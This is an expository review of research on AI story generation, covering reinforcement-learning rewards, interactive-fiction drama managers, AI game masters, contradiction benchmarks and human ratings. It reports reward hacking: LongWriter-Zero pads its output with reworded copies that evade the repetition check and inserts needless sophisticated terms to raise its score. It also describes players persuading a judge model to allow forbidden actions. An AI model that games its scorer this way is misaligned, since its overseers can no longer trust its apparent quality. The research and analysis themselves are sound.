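The researchers also added a human story to each group of five generated ones. Once a model's stories all score about the same, the model learns little from comparing them, and the human story gives it a better example to learn from. If the generated stories average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the human story scores 0.7, the human story's advantage would be 3. The program scales this down to 1.2 so that the human story doesn't dominate training.

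Training the model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,388 requests with human stories of up to 4,000 words cost less than $500. Two readers compared 60 pieces, not all of them fiction, and preferred the trained model to the original with a win rate of 67.5 percent. They rated it about equal to a model three times its size. In AI-judged tests, it kept most of its quality when the requested length rose to 12,000 words. The human stories helped most at the longer lengths and made little difference at shorter ones. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the same stories made it much worse, and Gurung and Lapata had a similar failure when they fine-tuned a model on chapters.

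Other researchers train a separate model to provide the reward. The reward model in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) writes an analysis of the stories before choosing between them. It agrees with human judgments of creativity 68 percent of the time, so a model that trains on this reward will often learn from a wrong answer. Guessing would give 50 percent if each judgment is a choice between two stories. *StoryAlign* (2026) introduces a reward model for stories and a test for comparing such models. *R2-Write* (2026) rewards reflection and revision steps as well as the final text, and reports better results than LongWriter-Zero, though its tests go well beyond fiction.

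### Padding, pleasing the scorer and sameness

Rewarding a model for length encourages padding. LongWriter-Zero was penalized for repeating itself, but it learned to insert earlier passages with slightly different wording, which the scoring program was less likely to catch. In the *POLARIS* tests, it often ran far over the requested length, and most of the lines in a typical story were copies. SuperWriter has a milder version of the problem and writes too much when asked for something short.

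A quality score can favor short stories, because they have fewer sentences in which to make mistakes. *POLARIS* therefore reduces the reward for stories shorter than requested. A story with a quarter of the requested length keeps half its reward.

Models also learn to write whatever their scorer rewards. LongWriter-Zero used sophisticated-sounding terms needlessly because they raised its writing reward. Models trained on the merits in the *POLARIS* rubric wrote overwrought prose. The researchers added this to the rubric as a fault, but human readers still found the final model's language heavy.

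One of its stories is about a reformed hacker on a first date who can't stop noticing weaknesses in systems and people. The narrator describes the date's first moments as a successful handshake with "Zero packet loss." One reader enjoyed the style but complained of "logical incoherence throughout the story". The other noted a "major drift from the prompt" and learned almost nothing about the date. The story thus had problems with both consistency and direction, but an AI judge gave it 15 out of 20 for coherence.

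The same training can also reduce variety. LongWriter-Zero occasionally began its texts with "Early morning" or a similar formula because such openings reliably scored well. GRPO can greatly amplify a slight preference like this. If three stories score 0.70 and a fourth scores 0.71 because of its opening, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73. It would get the same advantage if the others had scored 0.20 and it had scored 0.90. Over many requests, a tiny but consistent bonus for one opening could therefore make other openings rarer until they disappear.

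Gurung and Lapata found no such loss within chapters. About 33 percent of the words in their trained model's chapters were distinct, the same as before training. But that measure wouldn't detect plots repeated across stories. *POLARIS* cites several methods that reward variety directly, including DivPO, which adds diversity to the training objective, and DPWriter, which encourages varied plans.

### A reward for a whole book

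None of these methods rewards a complete novel. LongWriter-Zero was trained on outputs of about 10,000 words at most, and *POLARIS* on stories of up to 4,000. Gurung and Lapata trained on single chapters because whole books were less tractable.

One obstacle is the amount of text a model would have to generate during training. With five 90,000-word novels per group, GRPO would require about 600,000 tokens for a single comparison. At that length, SuperWriter's tree of 60 texts would total 5.4 million words for one request.

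Even if the cost fell, it would be hard to tell from a single score which parts of a novel had earned it. GRPO gives every token of a text the same advantage, so the sentence that introduces the locked drawer gets no more credit per token than a comma. Training would need a very large number of novels to identify the useful choices. SuperWriter's averaging would help because it compares plans separately from the prose, but it would need a judge that could read 60 novels and recognize which endings the earlier chapters had prepared for.

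Gurung and Lapata's reward could be used in a cheaper experiment. A model could read the first three chapters of a published novel, without the sketch or synopsis, and write down where the story is going. It would be rewarded if its notes made the real last chapter more probable. This would train the model to find an ending, not just to follow one, though it would still penalize a good ending that the novelist hadn't thought of. The experiment would need many more books, because the 22 training books provided 1,004 chapters but would provide only 22 endings, and Gurung and Lapata left out the last chapters.

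## Keeping a goal when the player can type anything

An outline can keep a novel coherent because one program writes every character. In interactive fiction, the player controls the most important character and may break the plan without knowing it exists. Riedl and Bulitko (2013), in *Interactive Narrative*, give the example of a player who, as Hamlet, kills Claudius in the first act. They ask what the other characters should do next, and whether the story can continue at all, since Shakespeare wrote nothing for that case.

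A language model can continue a story after any command. AI Dungeon would accept the murder and describe what happened next, just as it produced a giraffe once Janelle Shane had mentioned one. But when a program accepts every command and has no plan of its own, the player's last command determines where the story goes.

### A key in a well

One old solution is to write every possibility in advance, as the Choose Your Own Adventure books do. This quickly becomes impractical. If every passage offers a choices and the player reads d passages, the author needs

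passages = (a^d − 1) / (a − 1)

*Procedural Generation of Interactive Stories using Language Models* (Freiknecht and Effelsberg, 2020) gives a formula for the number of passages in a game that generates all its branches before play. With three choices per passage and ten passages per playthrough, the game must generate 29,524 passages, of which any one player reads ten.

In 1992 Joseph Bates proposed a drama manager, a program that monitors the game's world and steers the story toward a goal, usually by directing the other characters. Riedl and Bulitko describe two ways for such a program to respond when a player's action would break the plot. It can prevent the action from having its effect (intervention), or it can allow the effect and revise the plan to account for it (accommodation).

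For example, during the four-action plan for getting the book of essence out of the library, the player, as Ragnar, might reach the locked door with the key and type "throw the key down the well". The manager compares the action's effect with the facts the rest of the plan depends on. Ragnar must have the key to unlock the door, so the action is a threat. The manager could have ignored the action if he had whistled a tune instead, or thrown the key away after opening the door.

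To intervene, the manager changes the result. The key lands on a grating over the well, and Ragnar can pick it up again, so the old plan still works.

To accommodate the action, the manager lets the key sink and makes a new plan from the changed situation to the same ending. Suppose somebody has encoded a guard who carries a second key. In the new plan, the guard comes by on his rounds and unlocks the door so that Ragnar can take the book. If the player kills the guard, the manager has to find another way in, and if there is none, it can only intervene.

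Intervention takes little work, but a player who finds a grating over every well will realize that nothing he does matters. Accommodation gives his actions more weight but needs far more material. Neither helps much if the player has lost interest in the book, since both methods change only the route to the same ending.

### What more freedom costs

Clerc, Sallak and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative*, measured this conflict in a version of Little Red Riding Hood. The player is the hunter, and the story ends when the grandmother has her cake. Before then, the author also wants the hunter to kill the wolf while one of its victims is still alive in its belly. But a sensible hunter might well shoot the wolf on sight, and that scene would never happen.

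The researchers compared three managers, running 100 games with each. The first used a language model to turn any unforeseen proposal into a new action with its own preconditions and effects. The second accepted only actions that the author had written. The third did too, but blocked any that led to a dead end.

| | Invents new actions | Written actions only | Written actions, dead ends blocked |
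|---|---|---|---|
| Player's proposals accepted | 49% | 11% | 19% |
| Steps that were the manager's own events | 33% | 48% | 83% |
| Games that included the wolf scene | 42% | 61% | ensured by design |
| Games that reached the ending | 41% | 88% | ensured by design |

The permissive manager accepted over four times as many proposals as the second one but finished fewer than half as many stories. The third manager accepted more proposals than the second and also finished more stories, reaching the ending every time. Clerc and colleagues don't explain this, but it suggests that more freedom doesn't always mean less direction. They also cite research on games led by people, in which players who felt freer also tended to find the story better structured.

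A language model, GPT-5-mini, played the games in this experiment, so the figures can't show whether people would enjoy them. The method also requires an explicit record of the world at every step. AI Dungeon keeps no comparable record, so anyone making the same measurements would first have to reconstruct one from its text.

### Recognizing the end of a quest

Latitude tried to give AI Dungeon quests without adding that record. According to 50 Years of Text Games, the fall 2020 quest tracker was a second machine-learning model, trained to detect text such as "at last, you have claimed the sword!" that indicated the player had achieved a goal.

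The tracker could detect an ending but could not bring one about. It checked only the wording, so a boast, a dream, or a mention of a sword that had melted two pages earlier might have triggered it. Players could also type their own narration, so they could probably complete a quest fastest by writing that they had done so.

A game with a simulated world doesn't have this problem. In *Toward Automated Quest Generation in Text-Adventure Games* (2019), Ammanabrolu, Broniec and colleagues generated quests for TextWorld, a framework that builds small text adventures and enforces their rules. Each quest was a recipe, such as one for peanut butter cookies, where the player has to work out that the eggs are in the fridge and the flour is in the pantry, then collect and prepare the ingredients.

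One generator chose ingredients by how often they occurred together in about 20,000 recipes. Eggs and white sugar appeared together 3,774 times, while hot milk and orange juice appeared together only once. The other generator used a small network to write the ingredient list and a fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the recipe. The ingredients then went in plausible places, based on a hand-made chart of the house.

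Seventy-five people each played a one-room game and a five-room game, and rated both from 1 to 7. Players found randomly assembled quests the least coherent. In the five-room game, GPT-2's quests scored about one point higher for coherence than the random ones. GPT-2's quests also gave players the strongest sense of accomplishment, scoring about two points above a human-designed quest in the one-room game. The researchers suggest that GPT-2's quests required a wider range of actions, some unintuitive.

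They conclude that generated quests did at least as well as human ones. That is a generous reading, since each game had only about 15 players and the human designer was not required to have experience making games. Players also found the five-room games less coherent than the one-room games, which is a more useful result. Perhaps they found it harder to see what each errand was for. Contradictions are unlikely to be the main cause, because TextWorld kept track of every object in both kinds of game.

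### Language models as game masters

Freiknecht and Effelsberg combined the two approaches: GPT-2 wrote the prose, and ordinary code tracked the inventory and characters. The player chose from a list of actions instead of typing. GPT-2 received only the last 300 characters of the story, roughly 50 words, so people kept appearing and vanishing. To prevent this, the program replaced each new name with that of an existing character of the same gender. When the story reached the length the player had requested, the program checked whether the last few sentences were cheerful or gloomy and inserted a ready-made opening for a final paragraph in the same mood.

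Every test player found the games more credible with the character and consistency controls than without them, though 40 percent still noticed implausible behavior. The games chose endings by mood and word count, so the stories did not build toward them. The researchers also noticed that a joke or a game mechanic often entertained people more than coherence did.

Later systems intervene gently by giving the model a series of plot points to get through. *From Role-Play to Drama-Interaction* (2024) describes how a model given only the final plot point repeatedly asks the player to do whatever the script needs. The paper instead uses a "narrative chain" of smaller steps, and the model gives guidance only for the current one. In *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (2025), the model marks each plot objective as complete or incomplete before it replies, and has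 several strategies for leading a stray player back to the plot.

*IBSEN* (2024) instead has a "director" model rewrite the storyline to fit what the player has done. In five test plays, the story usually still reached its objective when the player seldom acted, but was less likely to reach it in the available turns when the player acted often. The researchers had already forbidden the player to act twice in a row because frequent rewriting disrupted the plot.

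All this depends on the model updating the record correctly. *RPGBENCH* (2025) tests models as game engines by counting two kinds of error: events that happen when their conditions aren't met, and quantities that don't change as they should. It would count an error if Ragnar's door opened without a key, or if he drank his only potion and still had it.

*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt at an automatic game master. It runs a simplified form of Dungeons & Dragons and, like Latitude's Voyage, stores the game state separately from the prose. One language model invents and narrates the story, while ordinary code builds three rooms, places the enemies and rolls the dice. Each map square can store what has happened there, so a chest broken in one turn is still broken when someone returns. The narrating model also receives a summary of the plot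 and the last three phases of play.

A second model judges every action before the narrator sees it. If a player tries to open a chest from two squares away, the judge should refuse. The researchers tested the judge with eleven kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery and jokes. In one attempt, a character stretches her arm like a cartoon superhero, and the player adds that the game master finds this so funny that he allows it.

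The game always has a goal, since it ends when the players defeat the monster in the third room or die. Nine experienced players tried it. Eight found the story at least fairly coherent, and all nine thought it kept to its theme. But six said that their choices had little or no effect, seven saw few surprises, and five felt that the game mostly failed to recognize what they were trying to do. The game refused some actions from all nine players, and six found its checks easy or fairly easy to get around.

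Berlaimont and colleagues attribute the weak effect of choices partly to the narrator's short history and partly to a conflict between protecting the plot and adapting it. Nine people are too few for precise conclusions, and the models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, were well behind the best of 2026. A stronger model might understand players better, but it would still need a rule for deciding when a player's idea justifies changing the plot. *CriticaLLM*'s judge checks only whether an action is allowed.

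### What heavy users ask for

Many people who generate fiction may not mind a story without a goal, though these systems treat it as a problem. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They found that 34 percent involved fiction, which they defined broadly enough to include roleplay and "what if" questions about existing characters. About half of the fiction was fan fiction, and over a quarter was sexually explicit.

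The top 2 percent of fiction users accounted for more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. Counting each user in the whole collection only once lowers the share of fiction from 34 percent to 7.1 percent.

Heavy users also repeated themselves. The researchers grouped near-identical opening prompts and calculated

repetition = 1 − (groups of prompts / fiction conversations)

Someone with 100 conversations in 15 groups would score 85 percent, which was the average for the ten most prolific users. The average was 69 percent for the top 2 percent of users and 42 percent for everyone with at least two fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues call people who request the same story over long periods "infinite story demanders". The most prolific one started almost the same scene, a medical emergency in a school clubroom, thousands of times over several months. The prompt broke off mid-sentence,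 and ChatGPT finished the story a little differently each time.

Another user wrote dozens of versions of a time-travel story about Meredith, a news editor, and Andrew, a journalist with a murder to solve. One 182-word prompt includes the solution, that Andrew's father is the killer. The user had already chosen the ending, so ChatGPT only had to supply the scenes and dialogue.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that this is common. It traces how people revised 275,635 story prompts from a larger release of the same collection. About 40 percent of the labeled edits changed, added, removed or continued plot events, compared with 4 percent for the setting. So these users care what happens, and they decide much of it themselves. Half of the groups of related prompts contained three or fewer, but the largest had 1,811. Roleplay produced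 some of the longest chains of revisions, perhaps because, unlike a short story, it has no natural place to stop.

All this is weak evidence that people enjoy stories without a goal. Gupta and colleagues don't know who the users were, why they wanted these stories or whether they shared them. Users may have repeated prompts because they enjoyed the results, and the researchers lean toward that view, citing people on Reddit who describe generated stories as addictive. But users may also have repeated prompts because the stories kept coming out wrong. The user with the clubroom scene often restarted the same prompt, then at some point put part of a reply into the next version, perhaps because one attempt was finally good enough to keep.

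The sample is also unusual. The conversations come from a free website that required no account, which may have attracted technically minded people and those who wanted to test the limits on explicit material. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose replies averaged 385 words. A story that short has little room to drift from its goal, and anyone who wanted a novel that built toward its ending would have had good reason to use another tool.

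## Counting contradictions by machine

A person can check a 385-word story for contradictions in a few minutes. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a program instead, because the more than 20 systems it compared wrote over 200 million words of fiction in total.

Older automatic scores are little use for finding contradictions. In the two models that Li, Guo and colleagues examined, passages with contradictions had a perplexity only 3 to 6 percent higher than the stories as a whole. Other scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a human one. That makes sense for translation, where good answers resemble each other, but two good mysteries with the same premise may have few phrases in common. If a story changed the detective's eyes from blue to brown, it would lose only one matching word. Research cited in *Lost in Stories*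 finds that these scores correlate only weakly with human judgments of long text. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) cites a similar result for questions about literary works, where AI judges did better.

### ConStory-Bench

Li, Guo and colleagues built a test called ConStory-Bench. They took stories from seven public collections and used the language model o4-mini to turn each one into a request for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. In one request, a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska makes a late delivery himself and runs into a bull moose. Of the 2,000 requests, 751 give only a premise, 432 an opening to continue, 422 an outline to expand, and 395 both a beginning and an ending.

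The test divides consistency errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | conflicting dates, conflicting durations, presence in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | false or missing memories, knowledge a character couldn't have, unexplained changes in skill, forgotten abilities |
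| World and setting | broken rules of the world, ignored social norms, shifting geography |
| Facts and details | changed appearance, confused names, mismatched numbers |
| Narration and style | confused point of view, clashing tone, sudden changes of style |

The checker, which also runs on o4-mini, works in four stages:

1. It scans the story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that might conflict.
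2. It compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For every contradiction, it records the two quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reason.
4. It saves all this in a standard format, so that anyone can look up the passages.

In one example, Dorian has blue eyes, and eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". This is clearly an error, but two of the other four examples printed with it are doubtful. In one, a narrator says he has been hitchhiking since he was 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has been doing it for about six years. The checker reports a conflict between ten years and six. But the first statement gives a starting date, around 1990, so both statements are true if the scene takes place in 1996. In the other doubtful example, somebody lives beneath the ruins of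 an opera house, and a later passage describes the opera house full of people. That passage begins "It happened on a night when", which sounds like a flashback.

### Errors per 10,000 words

A longer story has more room for mistakes, so the main score is a density:

error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

An 8,000-word story with two errors has a density of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A system's score is the average density of its stories, so an error counts for more in a short story than in a long one. One error adds 10 to the density of a 1,000-word story but only 1 to that of a 10,000-word story. Dividing a system's total errors by its total words would weight every error equally. The last column of the table uses this second method, calculated from the published averages.

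| System | Average words | Errors per story | Published score | All errors / all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 0.41 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 | 0.40 |
| SuperWriter | 6,036 | 0.38 | 0.674 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 0.73 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 | 1.00 |

GPT-5's score amounts to one reported error in about 88,000 words, or roughly one per novel. LongWriter-Zero does worse than Claude on the published score but equally well in the last column, probably because it sometimes stopped early and made errors in those short stories. Padding may also have helped it, since a copied line adds to the word count but rarely contradicts the original.

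The comparison is between complete systems that run on different models, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. DOME's last place therefore isn't evidence that its outline and memory cause contradictions.

Density also gives a flawless 800-word story the same score as a flawless 8,000-word one. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore added a ranking based on words / (1 + errors), which gives these two stories 800 and 8,000 points. But this ranking can reward length too much. A padded 13,000-word story with one error gets 6,500 points and ranks above a flawless 6,000-word story.

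Most systems made more errors when they were given only a premise. Claude's error score was 0.67 on those requests and 0.40 when the request fixed the beginning and the ending. GPT-5 made fewer errors with only a premise, scoring 0.11 compared with 0.19, so giving a system the ending doesn't reliably prevent contradictions.

The ConWriter tests used 20 of these requests and the same checker, so they provide scores for some newer models. For stories of at least 12,000 words written without ConWriter's help, Li, Yang and colleagues report 0.08 for GPT-5.4-nano, 0.33 for Qwen3.5-Plus and 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5 scored 0.20 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini 0.25, or five errors against six in 20 stories. With so few errors, the ranking could easily be due to chance. A weaker model may also write simpler stories, which leave less to contradict.

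### Where the errors fall

In the original test, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so length alone predicts Claude's errors much less well. The earlier compounding calculation assumes steady growth. If each error made the next more likely, the count should grow faster than the length.

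Li, Guo and colleagues write that contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story. The averages they give for seven subtypes are mostly a little earlier, with six between 34 and 49 percent and confusions of point of view at 12 percent. The gap between a fact and its contradiction was widest for geography, at 31 percent of the story, and was under 5 percent for point of view. In a 9,000-word story, the geography gap would be about 2,800 words.

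The contradictions come surprisingly early. Most of the contradicted facts appear about a fifth of the way into the story, so if the contradictions were spread evenly over the rest, their average position would be about 60 percent of the way through. Models may make fewer mistakes toward the end, or the checker may examine beginnings more thoroughly.

Errors were more common where the model was less certain of the next token. The measure of uncertainty here is entropy:

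H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where the sum covers the possible next tokens (in practice, the likeliest ones). Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and a 90 percent favorite against a single alternative gives 0.47. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, entropy averaged 1.14 bits over whole stories and 1.28 in the passages with errors, an increase of 12 percent. For a 4-billion-parameter version, the increase was 19 percent.

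Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly" and suggest running a check whenever entropy rises. Both the conclusion and the suggestion go too far. Contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are right, and the study compared contradictions with whole stories, not with correct sentences of the same kind. An average increase of 12 percent would also be a poor guide to whether any single sentence contains a contradiction.

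### How much the checker misses

To test the checker, the researchers had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. Of the checker's 622 reports, 550 matched planted errors, so it found 55 percent of the errors, and 88 percent of its reports were right by this standard. It did best on facts and details, at 62.5 percent, and worst on narration and style, at 35 percent.

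If the checker performs equally well on ordinary stories, the true error rate is the reported one multiplied by 0.88 / 0.55, or 1.6. Claude's rate rises from 0.52 to 0.83 and GPT-5's from 0.113 to 0.18. But that assumption is doubtful, because the 72 reports that matched no deliberate contradiction average 0.36 per story, four times the total reports per story for GPT-5. Either the checker raises fewer false alarms on ordinary stories, or some of the 72 were real mistakes that Qwen3 made without being told to. The checker may also miss more contradictions in ordinary stories, since accidental ones may be harder to spot than deliberate ones.

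Two professional web novelists read the same 200 stories and found far fewer errors, 17 percent according to the paper's text and 14 percent according to its results table. They received a dollar per story and finished in two days, which is about five minutes per story if they worked eight hours a day. That is enough time to skim a story but not to compare dates between chapters, so the result is weak evidence that a program checks better than a careful editor.

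If ordinary readers notice 17 percent of contradictions, and the corrected rates are about right, they would notice one error in every ten of Claude's stories and one in every four or five of DOME's. Most people would not notice the difference between 0.52 and 0.67. Readers also care about some errors more than others, but the score gives the same weight to a changed eye color as to a change in the murderer's identity. The novelists caught 24 percent of the errors in characterization but only 7 percent of those in facts and details, the category in which the checker did best.

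### A stricter checker

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used 100 of the same requests with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and revised instructions. This judge counted 6.2 errors per 10,000 words in stories of about 9,400 words that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote directly, more than nine times the rate for the same writing model in the ConWriter tests. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, was 5.4.

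These figures count each subtype at most once per story, which Wan and Chen say is how the benchmark's released code works. Counting every reported contradiction raises the figures to 9.3 and 8.0.

Wan and Chen also planted 120 blatant contradictions, some with about 100,000 words between the two halves. The judge found all of them, but it also reported the planted type of error in 6 of 24 harmless pairs of statements and filed a single real contradiction under about four subtypes. Scores from different checkers aren't comparable. The original checker probably reports too few errors and this one too many, so the true rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be anywhere between the two results.

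Contradictions are also harder to count in very long stories. When the judge read whole stories by an early version of Wan and Chen's system, it reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. The number per word fell by half, probably because the judge couldn't list every contradiction in so long a text. Wan and Chen now count only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, and have the judge compare those words with everything before them.

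They used this method to compare a running summary with a structured record like ConWriter's plus tools for searching earlier chapters. The table gives all reported contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Writing model | Memory | 10,000-word stories | 100,000-word stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Running summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Structured record | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Running summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
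| GPT-5.6 Luna | Structured record | 6.8 | 7.2 |

For Luna, the record made no real difference in short stories but a clear one in novel-length stories. Summaries and records also fail differently. In one story written from a summary, a prophecy stone sang in two early chapters. The summary changed the singing to humming, and a later chapter described the stone as singing for the first time in ages. In a story written from a record, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane partway through. The record stored the new name, and later chapters kept using it.

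### Planted plot holes

Contradictions that affect the plot are harder to find than a changed name. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) describes a way to plant them in stories written by humans. Suppose Ragnar can't swim in the first act of a story. A language model rewrites the story as if he could, and the program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third. In the combined story, Ragnar can't swim but later swims across a river. The program uses only facts of moderate importance, because changing a trivial fact wouldn't affect the plot and changing a central one would ruin the story. People then confirmed that each contradiction was real.

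The test had 414 stories averaging 731 words, half of which had a plot hole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 76 percent correctly, the same as a group of nine English students, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On longer stories, averaging 2,700 words, its accuracy fell to 56 percent, and the best model, o1, scored 61 percent. Letting o1 reason for longer didn't help. The models sometimes mistook a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale for a plot hole. People made fewer false reports but overlooked more plot holes.

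These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Wan and Chen's judge did far better on much longer stories, though it had to match two explicit statements, which is easier than matching a fact with its consequences.

Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best checker on classic tales and on modern retellings by language models. It reported errors in 14 percent of the originals, 27 percent of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53 percent of those by GPT-4o-mini. The figure for the originals gives a human baseline. ConStory-Bench lacks one, so it is hard to say whether half an error per 10,000 words is a lot. Human authors make such mistakes too. The Sherlock Holmes stories, which are still widely read, are inconsistent about where Dr. Watson was wounded in the war.

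### A perfect score for a story that goes nowhere

Of the 19 subtypes in ConStory-Bench, only "abandoned plot elements" comes close to measuring whether a story has a narrative goal. It covers important objects and mysteries that never come up again, characters' goals that disappear without resolution, and promised confrontations that never happen. Ragnar's book of essence would probably count. The subtype for effects without causes covers a rescue that had no setup, but it doesn't cover a story that never sets up later events.

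Wan and Chen report this subtype separately. In 100,000-word stories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.18 with a running summary and 0.85 with a record that lists the story's unkept promises. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the list made little difference, with scores of 1.94 and 1.90. Each score is the number of loose ends in a whole novel divided by the length of its last few chapters, which makes the results look worse than they are. The scores are close to the number per book, so the judge found about two abandoned threads in each of Luna's novels. *Finding Flawed Fictions* also lists unresolved storylines as a kind of plot hole, but its test doesn't include them.

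Even a perfect count of loose ends wouldn't show whether a story has a direction. If a detective walks to the office, reads the newspaper and goes home every day for 9,000 words, the story abandons no threads and contradicts nothing, so its error density is 0. A story can also close every thread it opens without any of them affecting the others.

A story with a strong goal may even score worse. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checker doesn't distinguish mistakes from intentional contradictions, such as those behind a surprise ending. Suppose a butler swears in chapter two that he spent the evening in the kitchen, and the last chapter reveals that he was in the library with the victim. The checker could count this reveal as an error, although the whole story was building toward it.

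## How readers, writers and AI judges rate long fiction

Someone who has read a whole mystery can usually tell a character's lie from an author's mistake, and can say whether the ending worked. But a novel takes hours to read, so researchers have mostly asked people to judge a page or less, or had another language model do the reading.

### Ratings from crowd workers

For years, researchers usually paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to rate passages from 1 to 5. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer tested this method in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), using 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Each prompt came with a human story, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote others. The researchers cut every story to at most 150 words, and three people rated each one.

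| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, human | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one kind of story each | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| English teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from running the same task on three days with new workers each time. On the second day, workers gave the human stories a lower grammar score than GPT-2's stories received. On the third day, workers gave the human stories almost the same relevance score as other workers gave GPT-2's. A research team that collected its ratings on only one of those two days could have concluded that GPT-2 wrote as well as people.

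Many workers hadn't read the stories properly. About 42 percent of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Amazon's records listed one worker's average time as six minutes per story, but the gaps between submissions showed it was 22 seconds.

The teachers separated the two kinds of story clearly, even though they rated them a week apart. They spent 87 seconds on each GPT-2 story, compared with 70 on each of the others, because they were trying to work out what the author had meant. They found coherence the hardest quality to judge in the GPT-2 stories, and all three teachers gave the same coherence score to only 13 percent of them. Teachers cost $187.50 for 200 stories, not much more than the $144 for crowd workers.

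The largest gap in the teachers' ratings was in relevance. Relevance roughly measures drift, since a story that leaves its prompt after two sentences has lost its premise. But 150 words are too few to show whether a story is building toward anything, and even the judges who compared DOC with Re3 didn't read whole stories.

### What writers keep

People have a better reason to read a long story closely if they are writing it. Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *STORIUM*, added a fine-tuned GPT-2 to Storium, a website where small groups take turns writing a story. The stories in their collection average about 19,000 tokens. A writer could press a button to get up to four sentences of continuation, then edit the text before publishing it. The researchers measured how much of it survived:

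share kept = generated words that survive in matching phrases / all generated words

A phrase counted only if it contained a word more informative than "the" or "of". If the model wrote 60 words and the writer kept a nine-word phrase, the share kept would be 15 percent.

Writers kept 15.6 percent of the text when the program used top-k sampling and 9.9 percent when it used nucleus sampling. Holtzman and colleagues had found that text from nucleus sampling came close to human text on several statistics, but these writers preferred top-k sampling.

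Writers kept 29.5 percent of the model's proper nouns and 13.5 percent of its other words. About 63 percent of the names they kept already belonged to the story's characters, so the model may only have copied them. Many of the rest were new, and some writers found those useful.

The share of a suggestion that a writer kept correlated most strongly with how relevant the writer found it. The correlation was 0.51 for relevance under top-k sampling, compared with 0.25 for coherence and 0.13 for fluency. In interviews, nine out of ten writers named relevance as the main thing to improve. GPT-2 mostly gave them fluent text that didn't fit their stories.

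Akoury and colleagues also had crowd workers rate the suggestions together with some of the preceding story. The workers hardly agreed, and their working times suggested that most had skipped the story. When the researchers removed it, agreement on fluency and coherence rose, but the ratings were less useful because the workers couldn't judge whether a suggestion fit a story they hadn't seen.

The share of suggested text that writers keep is a good measure of how useful a model is to a writer who already has a plan, but it doesn't show whether the model could plan a story itself. A writer may also delete a good suggestion because it conflicts with a better idea. The suggestions were short because longer ones had often become incoherent in early trials.

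### Experts and the problem of endings

For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues hired creative writing professors, literary agents and trained writers instead of crowd workers. They cite *All That's Human Is Not Gold* (Clark and colleagues, 2021), in which untrained evaluators did no better than chance at telling whether a person or GPT-3 had written a text. Those texts were only about 100 words long.

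Eight experts helped develop 14 yes-or-no tests of a story's creativity, and ten other experts applied them to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*. Three language models each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The table gives the percentage of judgments in which a story passed a test.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *The New Yorker* |
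|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability and coherence | 22.2 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 91.7 |
| Pacing | 8.3 | 52.8 | 61.1 | 94.4 |
| Ending | 8.3 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 91.7 |
| Original theme and content | 0 | 19.4 | 11.1 | 75.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 8.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 84.7 |

All three models did worse on endings than on coherence, while the human stories did equally well on both. This is what we would expect if a coherent story is easier to write than one that builds toward an ending. The evidence is thin, since each percentage for a single test is based on 36 judgments. The two tests also overlap, because one reason experts gave for passing a story on coherence was a surprising but earned conclusion.

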